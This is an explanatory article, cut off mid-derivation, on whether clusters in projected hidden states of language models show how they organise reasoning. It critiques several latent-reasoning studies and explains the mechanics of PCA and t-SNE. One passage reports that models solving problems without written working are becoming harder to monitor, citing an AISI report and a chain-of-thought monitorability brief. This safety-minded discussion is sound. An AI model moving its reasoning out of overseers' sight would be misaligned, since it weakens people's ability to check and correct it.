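# Do clusters of hidden states show how a language model organises its reasoning?

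## Hidden states, cluster plots and the claim they are used to support

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers and uses them to predict the next piece of text. Researchers who want to know how a model reaches its answers often study these numbers directly. Each list can have thousands of entries, so researchers compress it to two or three coordinates, plot each example as a point, and colour the points by benchmark, problem type or kind of reasoning step. Points of the same colour often cluster together.

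Some researchers draw conclusions about reasoning from such plots. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, plotted the internal states of one model on school mathematics and programming problems, saw different patterns for the two, and concluded that the model "can flexibly adjust its thinking strategy" to the type and difficulty of a problem. This conclusion goes well beyond the plotted points, and whether it is justified depends on what the points represent and what it would mean for a model to organise its reasoning.

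### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position, using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position, so a single pass over *T* tokens through *L* layers produces *L* × *T* hidden states. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process.

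A model with 32 layers produces 3,200 hidden states for a 100-token question. A plot usually shows one point per question or per reasoning step, so the researcher has to choose which hidden states each point represents.

Whether clusters appear can depend on which layer is plotted. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) added a vector for some concept at one of ten positions in a prompt, then plotted the hidden state at the prompt's last token. In all three model families, the points for the ten positions largely overlapped below a certain layer and formed ten separate clusters at that layer. By the last layer, the clusters had partly mixed again in a LLaMA model, but not in the Qwen and Gemma models. *Layer by Layer* (2024) avoids relying on a single layer by drawing the same plot, coloured by task, at many depths of Llama 2.

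Researchers must also choose which token's hidden state to use. The last token of a prompt is an attractive choice because information in these models flows only forwards through the text, so no earlier hidden state can draw on the whole question. But the state there also depends on what the last token is, perhaps a question mark in one dataset and a closing bracket in another. For written reasoning, researchers need one vector per step instead, so *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) splits the text into sentences and takes the hidden state at the final token of each.

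Other researchers average the hidden states of many tokens. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) takes the mean over all the tokens of a reasoning sentence, at layer 15 of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which gives one vector of 2,880 numbers per sentence. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) averages over a whole input at the final layer. An average depends less on which token happens to come last, but every word contributes to it, so two inputs with similar vocabulary tend to get similar averages whether or not the model handles them in the same way.

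It also matters whether the tokens come from the prompt or from text the model has generated. Prompt states are computed before the model writes an answer, and can reflect how it has processed the question and anything it has already worked out. States from generated text also reflect that text. If a model writes equations for one kind of problem and paragraphs for another, its hidden states will differ for that reason alone.

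### Models that reason without writing

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out readable intermediate steps before it answers. In latent reasoning, hidden states carry the intermediate computation instead. Every transformer does some latent reasoning between one token and the next, but only some are designed for it. *Reasoning Beyond Language*, a survey by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), sorts these models by whether the extra computation runs along the sequence of tokens or through the depth of the network.

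Coconut belongs to the group that works along the sequence. An ordinary model turns its last hidden state into a token and then looks up that token's vector as its next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, describe a "latent mode" in which Coconut instead uses the last hidden state directly as the next input, without producing a token. They train the model in stages, starting from problems with written solutions. At stage *k*, latent steps replace the first *k* written steps, and the model learns only from its errors on the remaining text. Nothing in the training specifies what a latent step should contain, so finding out requires examining the vectors.

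Huginn-3.5B, the model in the plots by Du and colleagues, adds depth instead. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built it from three parts. A "prelude" of two layers turns the input tokens into vectors *e*. A block *R* of four layers then runs over and over, starting from random noise *s*₀:

*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

A "coda" of two layers converts the last state into a prediction. With the default of 32 repetitions, the model's eight layers perform as much computation as 132 layers (2 + 4 × 32 + 2). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with worked examples in the prompt, Huginn solved none after one pass through the block and between 35% and 42% after 32, depending on how strictly the answer was extracted. Each repetition produces a vector of 5,280 numbers for every token, so anyone plotting the states must also choose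 which of the 32 steps to plot, or whether to draw all of them as a path.

Interest in hidden states is growing as models do more without writing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. One of its tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes.

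Part of this comes from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without written steps, and that some architectural changes also help. Astra may reflect both. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had built part of Astra with recurrent depth, the method behind Huginn. The machine-learning writer Raschka cautioned that repeating layers does not by itself stop a model from writing out its steps, and that a larger ordinary model would shift computation out of the text in much the same way.

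If a model doesn't write out its reasoning, people who want to check it need another method. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) name two options, probing the model's internal activations and translating latent states back into text. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, all else equal, to prefer architectures that need written steps for long reasoning until interpretability methods offer similar insight. A cluster plot takes about the least work of any interpretability method, so it would be very useful if it worked.

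### From vectors to a picture

Three methods produce most of the plots. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most and keeps the first two or three. t-SNE arranges the points on a page so that near neighbours in the original space tend to stay near neighbours. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and searches for a flat layout that preserves the links. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the hidden states while the model stays fixed. It measures how well a flat boundary can separate the labels and does not produce a plot.

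Suppose a researcher takes 200 arithmetic problems from one benchmark and 200 commonsense questions from another. A typical arithmetic problem is to work out how many rolls remain after a baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30. A typical commonsense question is where a visitor would leave a wet umbrella, with five places to choose from. The researcher records the hidden state at layer 20 for the last token of each prompt, runs t-SNE on these states, and colours the arithmetic points blue and the commonsense points orange. Two clusters appear, with a few points between them. The researcher writes under the plot that the model organises its reasoning into a numerical mode and a commonsense mode.

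This plot is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* contains a t-SNE plot of sentiment, arithmetic and question-answering inputs for three small GPT-2-family models, and presents the partly separate groups as support for the hypothesis that such models form "task-aware abstractions".

### What "organises its reasoning" can mean

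The phrase sounds like a single claim. It covers at least four, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The weakest version of the claim is that the labels can be read from the hidden states. A linear probe could show this by separating the baker prompt from the umbrella prompt, and it would almost certainly succeed, since only one of them is full of numbers. The claim is more interesting when the label is not visible in the question. Du and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from Huginn's latent steps whether the answer would be correct. Its ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, was close to 1.0 on the school mathematics problems and around 0.8 on the programming problems. The states therefore carry information about whether the answer will be correct, but this does not show that they fall into groups.

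The claim that hidden states form clusters is separate from the claim that a linear probe can tell their labels apart. Clusters are dense regions with emptier space between them, which an algorithm could find without seeing the labels. If the left half of one round cloud of points is coloured blue and the right half orange, a linear probe will separate the colours perfectly, even though the points form a single cluster. Real hidden states can also lack clear groups. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports that HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions, assigned 77.1% of the paper's sentence vectors to no group. The main analysis instead used K-means, which places every point in one of however many groups the user requests, in this case twelve.

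A stronger claim is that the groups match ways of reasoning, not just kinds of text. A way of reasoning, or reasoning regime, is a way of computing an answer that recurs across problems and differs from other ways. Kinds of text are the obvious alternative explanation, because they produce groups on their own. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found clear clusters, corresponding to semantic and syntactic categories, in UMAP plots of final-layer states.

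Some evidence does bear on ways of reasoning, but the effects can be modest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained a probe on each of 25 tasks to separate successful from failed states, then tested it on the other tasks. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average score was 0.71 between tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 between tasks of different types, where 0.5 is guessing. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore did not depend on the tasks sharing a reasoning type. Tasks of the same type may also share vocabulary, so even the remaining difference may not be due to reasoning.

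The strongest reading of the claim is that the model's computation depends on the groups, so changing which group a state belongs to changes what the model computes next. Observing states cannot establish this. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) therefore first measures what latent vectors contain and then, as a separate step, alters them to see whether the output changes in a predictable way. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that hidden-state trajectories should be the default object of study in research on how models reason, but treats results from probes alone as only suggestive, because a state can contain information that the model does not use.

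These readings differ in strength, but a stronger one does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, a model could depend heavily on a direction in its hidden states along which the points vary smoothly, without forming any clusters.

### The argument from picture to claim

The sentence under the invented plot asserts the strongest reading. To get there from two islands on a page, the researcher needs four premises:

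1. (Faithfulness) The groups in the plot exist in the original high-dimensional space.
2. (Clusters) Those groups are real clusters, denser than their surroundings, and not just regions that the labels pick out.
3. (Reasoning) The clusters track differences in how the model reasons, and not a confound, meaning some other property that varies together with the label.
4. (Use) The model uses the cluster structure when it computes its answers.

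Each of them could fail in the baker and umbrella example. Faithfulness fails if t-SNE has created a gap that is not in the original vectors. Clusters could fail for a less familiar reason. The researcher sampled two benchmarks and nothing in between, so the gap may only reflect which questions the researcher collected. Questions that mix the two, such as whether 66 rolls would fit in a shopping bag, might fill it.

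The plot looks weakest as evidence about reasoning. The two sets of questions differ in numbers, length, topic and layout, and only one set ends in a list of options. The hidden states come from the last token of the prompt, which is where the layouts differ. A model could therefore produce the same two clusters by processing the questions without any reasoning.

Even if the first three premises hold, Use could still be false. Erasing the difference between the two groups from the hidden states might leave the model's answers unchanged. A sharper projection or another thousand questions from the same two benchmarks would not rule this out, because the plot shows only where the states lie, not what the later layers do with them.

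If t-SNE created the gap between the clusters, the plot is no longer a reason to think that the model handles arithmetic and commonsense questions in quite different ways. The model may still do so, since an argument with a false premise can have a true conclusion.

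## How published studies read cluster plots

The researcher with the baker and umbrella questions drew a conclusion from the plot alone, but most published papers also report other measurements. Some of these measurements are good, but they often support a different claim from the one in the plot's caption.

What a plot could show depends heavily on what its colours represent. Researchers use them to mark the benchmark or task an example came from, a subset of one benchmark, a step in the computation, or whether the final answer was right. In two of the studies below, an algorithm assigned the colours using the same points the plot displays. Each choice fails to rule out different alternative explanations.

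### Colours for benchmarks and tasks

*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, a study of small GPT-2 models, contains two t-SNE figures that support opposite conclusions. Both show prompts as processed by distilgpt2, gpt2 and gpt2-medium, from smallest to largest. One figure covers three synthetic tasks and uses a perplexity of 3. Perplexity sets roughly how many neighbours t-SNE tries to keep close to each point. The groups overlap in distilgpt2, begin to separate in gpt2 and separate well in gpt2-medium. The paper concludes that larger models organise their representations in a more separable way.

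The other figure covers four tasks (sentiment, addition, grammar correction and plurals) at a perplexity of 5. Here the smaller models have more distinct clusters, while gpt2-medium shows gradual transitions between tasks. The paper suggests this is because the embeddings of larger models may become "more abstract or compressed". Since the paper treats separation in the largest model as good organisation in one figure and the lack of it as abstraction in the other, it is hard to see what plot would have counted against that model.

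The paper also trained linear probes to identify the task. Their accuracy was 67% for distilgpt2, 60% for gpt2 and 73% for gpt2-medium. The paper describes this as a consistent improvement with scale and says that more distinct clusters accompany more accurate probes. But gpt2 has the least accurate probe and the middle position in the three-task figure. A second set of probes, trained layer by layer, approached 90% in the final layers of gpt2-medium, where the separate final-layer probe reached 73%, and such a large difference between similar tests makes the accuracies a weak basis for ranking the three models.

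Even a clear and stable ranking would say little about reasoning, because the study averages over whole prompts and the tasks differ in vocabulary.

Du and colleagues compared SVAMP, a set of school mathematics questions, with MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks. They ran Huginn on each problem 100 times from different random starting noise, kept the problems that produced both right and wrong answers, and plotted the resulting paths in three dimensions with PCA. The paths settled sooner on the mathematics problems, which typically need only two or three arithmetic operations. This is the main evidence they describe for concluding that the model adjusts its thinking strategy.

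Faster settling is weak evidence for a change of strategy. A numerical equation solver needs fewer iterations on an easy equation than on a hard one, even though it uses the same method for both. Huginn's states in this study also cover every token of the answer, which is Python code in one dataset and a short solution to a word problem in the other. Source identity, meaning anything that distinguishes one dataset from the other, could account for the difference without any change in how the model reasons.

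### Colours for subsets

Comparing parts of a single benchmark removes some of these differences, since the questions share a source and usually a layout. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Coconut and CODI, two latent reasoning models built on GPT-2 small. CODI learns to reason in hidden states by imitating a version of itself that writes out its steps. Both models take six latent steps before answering.

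The researchers used all 8,792 problems in GSM8K and sorted them into seven categories, from geometry (210 problems) to money and pricing (2,741). A program assigned the categories by searching for keywords, checking the more specific categories first. It could put a question about the cost of fencing a rectangular garden in geometry or in money depending on the order of the lists, even though the arithmetic is the same. If the categories had formed clusters, the obvious explanation would have been shared vocabulary, because the categories were defined by keywords.

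Measures of how the states move from step to step looked similar in all seven categories, and the researchers concluded that the patterns mainly reflect the model's architecture rather than the mix of problem types. In the PCA plots, the main directions of variation followed the latent step, not the type of problem. This negative result is useful but limited, because a study using two small models and a keyword search could easily miss a real difference in reasoning.

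Du and colleagues report different patterns for different types of problem within one dataset. They support this with plots of individual problems, but any two problems, even two of the same type, will produce somewhat different paths. To link the differences to type, they would need to show that paths for problems of the same type resemble each other more than paths for problems of different types.

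### Colours for steps

Colours can also show which step of the computation a state comes from. Du and colleagues found that Huginn's states change sharply in the early steps, more smoothly in the middle, and hardly at all by the end. They suggest the early changes probably reflect exploratory reasoning, perhaps including search or backtracking, and the middle steps probably refine the result.

Huginn repeats one block from a random start, so large early moves are expected, and the moves must eventually shrink if the process converges, whether or not the model is searching for anything. In the paper's appendix, the researchers translated the states into tokens while the model worked on one-digit arithmetic. At step 16, the five most probable tokens were the same for all six example questions, in almost the same order. This method therefore showed no sign that the model was exploring different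 solutions by then.

The same appendix has more suggestive cases. For (3 × 2) + 1, the top token was 6 at steps 32 and 48, and 7 at step 64. Six is the value of the bracket, so the model may have computed the parts in order. For (8 − 2) + 2, the top token was 6 from step 32 to step 64, and the answer was wrong. A few selected examples cannot establish a general pattern, but they give some evidence about what the model computes, which the PCA plots do not settle.

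Duraipandian and colleagues plotted the six latent steps of Coconut and CODI using five projections: PCA, t-SNE, UMAP, dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) and PHATE. DMD fits a linear rule that takes each state to the next, then plots the states along the rule's leading directions. PHATE builds distances from simulated diffusion between neighbouring points. The table gives the paper's descriptions of the standard versions of both models.

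| Projection | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Early steps in a lower group, late steps in an upper one | Early steps on the left, late steps on the right |
| t-SNE | Last step gathered in one island, first step scattered round the edge | Small patches that run into each other |
| UMAP | A separate region for each step | Third and fourth steps in one cluster, beginning and end in the other |
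| DMD | States start near the centre and spread outwards | Two dense groups at every step |
| PHATE | A separate region for each step, with beginning and end close together | Two groups with the steps interleaved |

These descriptions are not very consistent. Coconut's last states spread out under DMD, which the paper interprets as the model exploring many paths, but they collapse into one island under t-SNE, which it interprets as the model committing itself. The appendix even describes the t-SNE island as the same compression visible under DMD. PHATE places Coconut's first and last steps close together, and the paper suggests that this may reveal a shortcut through the reasoning, but PCA places them in opposite groups. CODI's steps divide into early and late groups in one plot and into middle and outer groups in another.

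The researchers say that they use the projections only for visualisation and compute every metric on the original vectors. But in their discussion, they use the DMD plots to conclude that Coconut follows a "computation" strategy, in which it maintains many candidate paths, while CODI follows a "classification" strategy, in which it moves between two modes. The t-SNE plots alone offer little support for either conclusion.

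The hidden states could also separate by step even if the steps contributed nothing to the answer, because GPT-2 adds a position vector to each input and each latent step has one more latent step before it than the previous one.

Differences in training can have a similar effect. *A\*-Thought-V2* (2026) used PCA to plot latent tokens and ordinary text tokens from a model's work on a competition mathematics problem. The latent tokens formed a compact cluster, which the paper interprets as a sign that they encode "structured compressed reasoning information". But in training, each text token has a single correct target, while each latent token has a blend of several. The paper uses this difference to explain why the model's predictions are less certain at latent positions. The same difference might also explain the cluster.

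### Colours computed from the points

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, computed their labels from the plotted data, whereas the studies above took theirs from outside the hidden states. They had three models write out numbered reasoning steps, turned each step into a list of numbers, and used K-means to divide the steps into five clusters. They then plotted the same lists with t-SNE for four benchmarks: GSM8K, SocialIQA, MATH and MuSiQue. The points were coloured by K-means cluster. The colours separated clearly, and the researchers took this to suggest "distinct structural modes of reasoning".

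Colouring the points by cluster is circular, because the clusters are only being checked against themselves. The colours would have separated in any case, since k-means cuts the space into five regions with no overlap and t-SNE mostly keeps the points of one region together on the page. Similarly, if someone lined up 500 people by height, divided the line into five equal bands and gave each band a different coloured hat, the colours would separate perfectly, but nobody would conclude that there are five kinds of people.

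The way Yu and colleagues represented a step makes matters worse. They took the hidden states of the step's tokens as the rows of a matrix *X*ₜ, and added each step to a running total:

*G*ₜ = *G*ₜ₋₁ + *X*ₜᵀ*X*ₜ

The representation of step *t* is the list of the 64 largest eigenvalues of *G*ₜ, which measure how much the matrix stretches space along certain directions. Adding a matrix of the form *X*ᵀ*X* at each step cannot lower any eigenvalue, so every number in the list stays the same or grows. The full set of eigenvalues of *G*ₜ adds up to the sum of the squared lengths of all token vectors so far, so the representation is partly a measure of how much text the model has written. K-means may simply have divided the steps into early, middle and late.

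The paper's figures fit this explanation closely. The paper reports the average position of the steps in each cluster, and the averages for the Llama model are listed below in ascending order.

| Benchmark | Earliest cluster | Second | Third | Fourth | Latest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.16 | 1.58 | 2.14 | 3.09 | 6.47 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.18 | 1.65 | 2.07 | 3.06 | 6.46 |
| GSM8K | 1.17 | 1.56 | 2.06 | 3.15 | 6.50 |

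Questions about social situations and questions about arithmetic produce almost the same five numbers. Yu and colleagues treat this consistency across benchmarks as a sign that their clusters are robust, but we would also expect it if the clusters reflected position.

The researchers read the steps in each cluster and named the clusters, which is a sensible check, but the names are not reassuring. On SocialIQA, "option analysis" comes first and "scenario description" comes fourth, although one would expect a model to describe the scenario before weighing the options. A better test would be to represent each step using only its own tokens, correct for length, and check whether clusters with the same meanings reappear.

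Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, coloured their plots in the same circular way but followed them with a stronger test. They collected final-layer hidden states at the ends of sentences from eight models, giving about 40,000 transitions between sentences. A linear rule that predicted each state from the one before explained about 51% of the variance. They then fitted a mixture of four Gaussians, bell-shaped clouds of points, to the rule's errors and plotted the errors coloured by Gaussian. They call the result "distinct clusters" and interpret the clusters as phases such as systematic decomposition, answer synthesis and failure loops.

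The plot adds little to the fit that produced the colours, but the next experiment is evidence that one linear rule is not enough. Carson and Reisizadeh built a model that switches between four linear rules and tested it on reasoning they had held back from the fitting. It explained about 68% of the variance, against 51% for the single rule.

The prediction result is much weaker evidence for four phases of reasoning. Four straight segments fit a smooth curve better than one straight line does, even when the curve doesn't have four distinct parts. The data also pool several models and benchmarks, so the four rules could partly reflect which model wrote a sentence or which benchmark it was answering. The result also doesn't depend on the names given to the regimes, such as "failure loop".

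### Colours for right and wrong answers

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem ensures that the question's topic, wording and format cannot explain any difference between them. Du and colleagues made this comparison with their 100 runs per problem. Runs that ended in a right answer followed compact, similar paths, while runs that ended in a wrong answer were more dispersed. They report that the patterns of right and wrong runs differed in all 1,654 SVAMP problems and all 179 MBPP problems that had both right and wrong answers.

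One published interpretation of cluster plots is that incorrect runs "lack a stable and consistent reasoning pattern". But an arithmetic problem has one right answer and many wrong ones. If the hidden states merely reflect the answer the model is about to give, correct runs will cluster and incorrect runs will scatter, however the model reasoned. Comparing runs that reached the same wrong answer would help distinguish these explanations.

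Du and colleagues followed the plots with four geometric metrics. At each step, Huginn has one hidden state per answer token, and these form a matrix. Let σ₁, σ₂, … be its singular values, largest first, which measure how far the matrix extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Three of the metrics are then

- entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ²
- effective rank = exp(−Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ), where *q*ᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ
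- anisotropy = *p*₁, the share of the largest direction

The fourth measure, intrinsic dimension, is an estimate of how many coordinates are needed to describe the states locally, based on the distances between neighbouring tokens. Correct answers had higher entropy, anisotropy and intrinsic dimension, and lower effective rank.

The paper interprets higher entropy as richer information and lower effective rank as less noise, but the formulas do not support such different interpretations. Both metrics measure how evenly the matrix spreads over its directions, and they differ only in whether the singular values are squared first. Squaring gives more weight to the largest values, so the metrics can move in opposite directions even though neither formula distinguishes information from noise. A difference in length between right and wrong answers could also shift the metrics by itself, because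 a matrix with ten rows, for example, cannot have an effective rank above ten.

The correctness classifier is the best evidence in the paper. It is a two-layer transformer, much more flexible than a linear probe, and its input is the hidden states averaged over all the answer's tokens. Its ROC-AUC was near-perfect on SVAMP, and it scored 0.884 on GSM8K, about 0.8 on MBPP and 0.671 on CommonsenseQA.

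A classifier could reach an AUC near 1 on SVAMP by detecting which problems Huginn can solve, without being able to tell a good attempt at a problem from a bad one. Du and colleagues drew 20 answers for each of 1,000 test problems. For 454 problems every answer was wrong, for 486 every answer was right, and only 60 had a mixture. If the mixed problems had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a classifier given only this grouping would score about 0.998.

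Another result suggests that the classifier does somewhat more than this. When Du and colleagues used it to choose among the 20 answers, accuracy on SVAMP rose from 51.7% to 53.8%. The 486 problems with only right answers contribute 48.6 points regardless of the choice, so the improvement has to come from the 60 mixed problems, where the number of right choices rose from about 31 to about 52. The overall improvement is small, but it is better evidence than the AUC of whether the states distinguish good attempts from bad ones on the same problem.

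The classifier may detect correctness partly from the answer's text, since Huginn's states cover the answer's tokens. The claim that the model changes its thinking strategy between mathematics and programming remains untested, because nobody trained the classifier to detect a strategy. A classifier trained on commonsense questions also improved the choice of answers on mathematics problems. This is, if anything, evidence against the claim, because it suggests that part of the signal is common to both kinds of problem.

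The signal also appears without latent reasoning. Du and colleagues trained similar classifiers on the layers of ordinary models, and on SVAMP these classifiers reached 0.970 for Llama-2-7B and 0.992 for Mistral-7B.

Duraipandian and colleagues found almost no information about correctness in their plots of Coconut and CODI. The average paths for right and wrong answers nearly overlapped in Coconut's PCA plot, and they described the t-SNE signal as weak for both models. The original vectors did differ somewhat. In versions of both models with extra supervision of the latent steps, small and moderate amounts of noise in the input disturbed the wrong runs more than the right ones. Hidden states may therefore carry information about correctness even when a plot has no visible groups, and visible groups are not enough to establish a strategy.

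The paper is inconsistent about path length. According to its discussion, shorter paths lead to right answers in CODI, but according to its appendix, paths are slightly longer for right answers in both models. Both statements concern distances in the original space, so a conclusion based on such measurements can still be wrong if the text misreports them.

### What the plots are good for

Researchers still have good reasons to plot hidden states. A plot can reveal errors that a summary statistic hides. Suppose twenty arithmetic prompts form a small cluster far from the rest, and a researcher finds that all twenty lost their final line when the file was converted. An accuracy score would have hidden the mistake. A plot can also be useful because it suggests a hypothesis nobody had thought to test, even if it doesn't prove it.

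A problem arises when the same plot both suggests a claim and serves as the evidence for it. This also happens outside language model research. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use projections both to explore data and to confirm conclusions, in ways that may lead to bias or spurious readings. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers and warned against inferring relationships between clusters from projections that often do not preserve the distances between them.

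Many researchers on latent reasoning take more care than this. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* colours reasoning paths by the regimes its method recovered, and that plot alone would be open to the objection about circularity. But the paper also reports that keeping the regimes' identities fixed gave a substantially better predictive fit than permuting them at random, in every combination of model, dataset and layer. This comparison is stronger evidence than another coloured path because it could have failed.

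*Latent-JEPA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of latent reasoning about chemistry, is probably the best example of the practice. The researchers trained versions of Coconut to predict representations of the remaining text, the resulting molecule, or both before writing a solution. They plotted the final latent states with t-SNE, coloured the points by task family within one benchmark, and called the plot exploratory. They made their main comparisons on the states themselves.

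Zhao and colleagues tested whether the latent states reveal more than the type of task. They fitted a linear map from each latent state to a representation of the correct molecule, then tested it on new problems. The average cosine similarity between prediction and target, where 1 means the same direction, rose from 0.186 in the baseline to 0.397 in the version trained on both kinds of prediction. When they shuffled the correct molecules among problems of the same task, the predictions matched their own molecules better than the shuffled ones, a difference that knowledge of the task alone could not produce.

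Training had rewarded the model for predicting the same molecular representations that the test used, so some improvement was expected. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tested whether problems with similar molecules had similar latent states, this time comparing the molecules by their fingerprints, a standard description of chemical structure that was not a training target. The rank correlation was 0.029 in the baseline and 0.329 in the version trained on both.

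In one study, a t-SNE plot would have misled readers about which version of the model had learned most about the outcome. The version trained to predict text showed the clearest separation between task families, and its families were also the tightest in the original space. But the version trained to predict molecules was best at identifying the correct molecule from the latent state. The version trained on both identified it 75.0% of the time, against 30.8% for the baseline, although its task families were no tighter than the baseline's.

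## Whether groups in the plot exist in the original space

The first premise, Faithfulness, can fail in two ways. A plot can show distinct groups when the original vectors have only faint ones or none (a false positive), or it can show a shapeless blob when the original vectors fall into clear groups (a false negative). PCA, t-SNE and UMAP differ in which of these errors they tend to produce because they work differently.

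### What PCA keeps and what it drops

The perpendicular directions that PCA finds are the eigenvectors of the hidden states' covariance matrix, and the variance along each direction is its eigenvalue λ. A flat plot uses the two directions with the largest eigenvalues. For states with *D* entries, the share of the variance it keeps is

(λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)

and the rest is missing from the page.

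A PCA plot drops some directions of the original space, which can reduce the distance between points but never increase it. If two groups lie 6 units apart on the plot, they are at least 6 units apart in the original space.

The gap between the groups can still be a tiny part of how the states differ. Suppose each hidden state has 1,000 entries that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages for two benchmarks differ by 6 units along a single direction. With enough examples, PCA will find that direction and the plot will show two clear groups, but it will keep only about 1% of the variance. In the original space, two questions are typically 44.7 units apart if they come from the same benchmark and 45.1 units apart if they come from different ones. Researchers can report the share of variance in one line, which lets readers see how much the plot leaves out.

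Points that overlap on a PCA plot may lie far apart in the directions that PCA dropped, so closeness on the plot is much weaker evidence about the original space than distance is. Chari and Pachter (2023) point out in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, a critique of projections in biology, that PCA on equidistant points amounts to a random projection. Some of the points then look like outliers or small groups by chance.

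### How t-SNE and UMAP place points

t-SNE has no fixed directions. It converts distances into affinities, once for the original vectors and once for the points on the page, and moves the points on the page until the two sets of affinities agree as well as possible.

Let *d*ᵢⱼ be the distance between points *i* and *j* in the original space. The affinity of *j* to *i* is

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

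where the sum runs over every point *k* except *i*. Nearby points get high affinities and distant points get affinities close to zero. Because of the denominator, the affinities around each point add up to 1.

The bandwidth σᵢ controls how fast affinity falls with distance, and the researcher sets it indirectly by choosing a perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the entropy of the affinities around a point. If a point's affinity were divided equally among 30 others, its perplexity would be exactly 30. The algorithm adjusts σᵢ for each point separately until the perplexity matches the chosen value, so σᵢ is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. It then averages the two directions and divides by the number of points *n*, which gives one affinity per pair:

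*p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*

On the page, where *e*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the two plotted points, the affinity has a different form, based on Student's t-distribution:

*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + *e*ᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + *e*ₖₗ²)⁻¹

The function 1 / (1 + *e*²) falls off slowly as the distance *e* between two plotted points grows. It drops to a hundredth of its maximum at about 10 units, whereas the bell curve exp(−*e*²) does so at about 2 units. Moderate differences in affinity therefore produce wide gaps in the plot.

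The algorithm starts from small, usually random, positions and moves the points step by step to reduce the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of affinities:

KL = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ)

t-SNE penalises a layout heavily for placing close neighbours far apart, but only lightly for placing distant points side by side. In an opening phase called early exaggeration, it multiplies the input affinities by a constant, often 12, which pulls neighbours into tight clumps. The objective has many local minima, so the final layout can depend on where the points started.

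UMAP works similarly. It gives each link between neighbours a weight that falls with distance, then pulls linked points together and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. The weights depend on how much farther away a neighbour is than the nearest one, so neighbours at distances of 10, 10.1 and 10.2 get the same weights as neighbours at 1, 1.1 and 1.2.

### One plot, very different data

To compare the groups in a plot with the groups in the original data, a researcher needs a measure that works in both spaces. A common choice is the silhouette score. For a point *i*, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

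*s*(*i*) = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The score for a whole dataset is the average over all points. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, around 0 when points are about as close to the nearest other group as to their own, and negative when points are closer to another group.

Now take 20 points in two groups of ten. The squared distance between two points is 1 if they are in the same group and 4 if they are in different groups, so the distances are 1 and 2. Every point has *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, so the silhouette score is 0.5.

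Next, suppose we add 99 to every squared distance. We can do this by giving each point its own extra coordinate, which is √49.5 (about 7) for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds 49.5 + 49.5 = 99 to their squared distance. The squared distances are now 100 and 103, so the distances are 10 and 10.149. The silhouette score falls to about 0.015, so by this measure the groups have almost disappeared.

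t-SNE cannot detect the change. Adding a constant *C* to a squared distance multiplies its term in the affinity formula by a fixed factor:

exp(−(*d*² + *C*) / 2σ²) = exp(−*C* / 2σ²) × exp(−*d*² / 2σ²)

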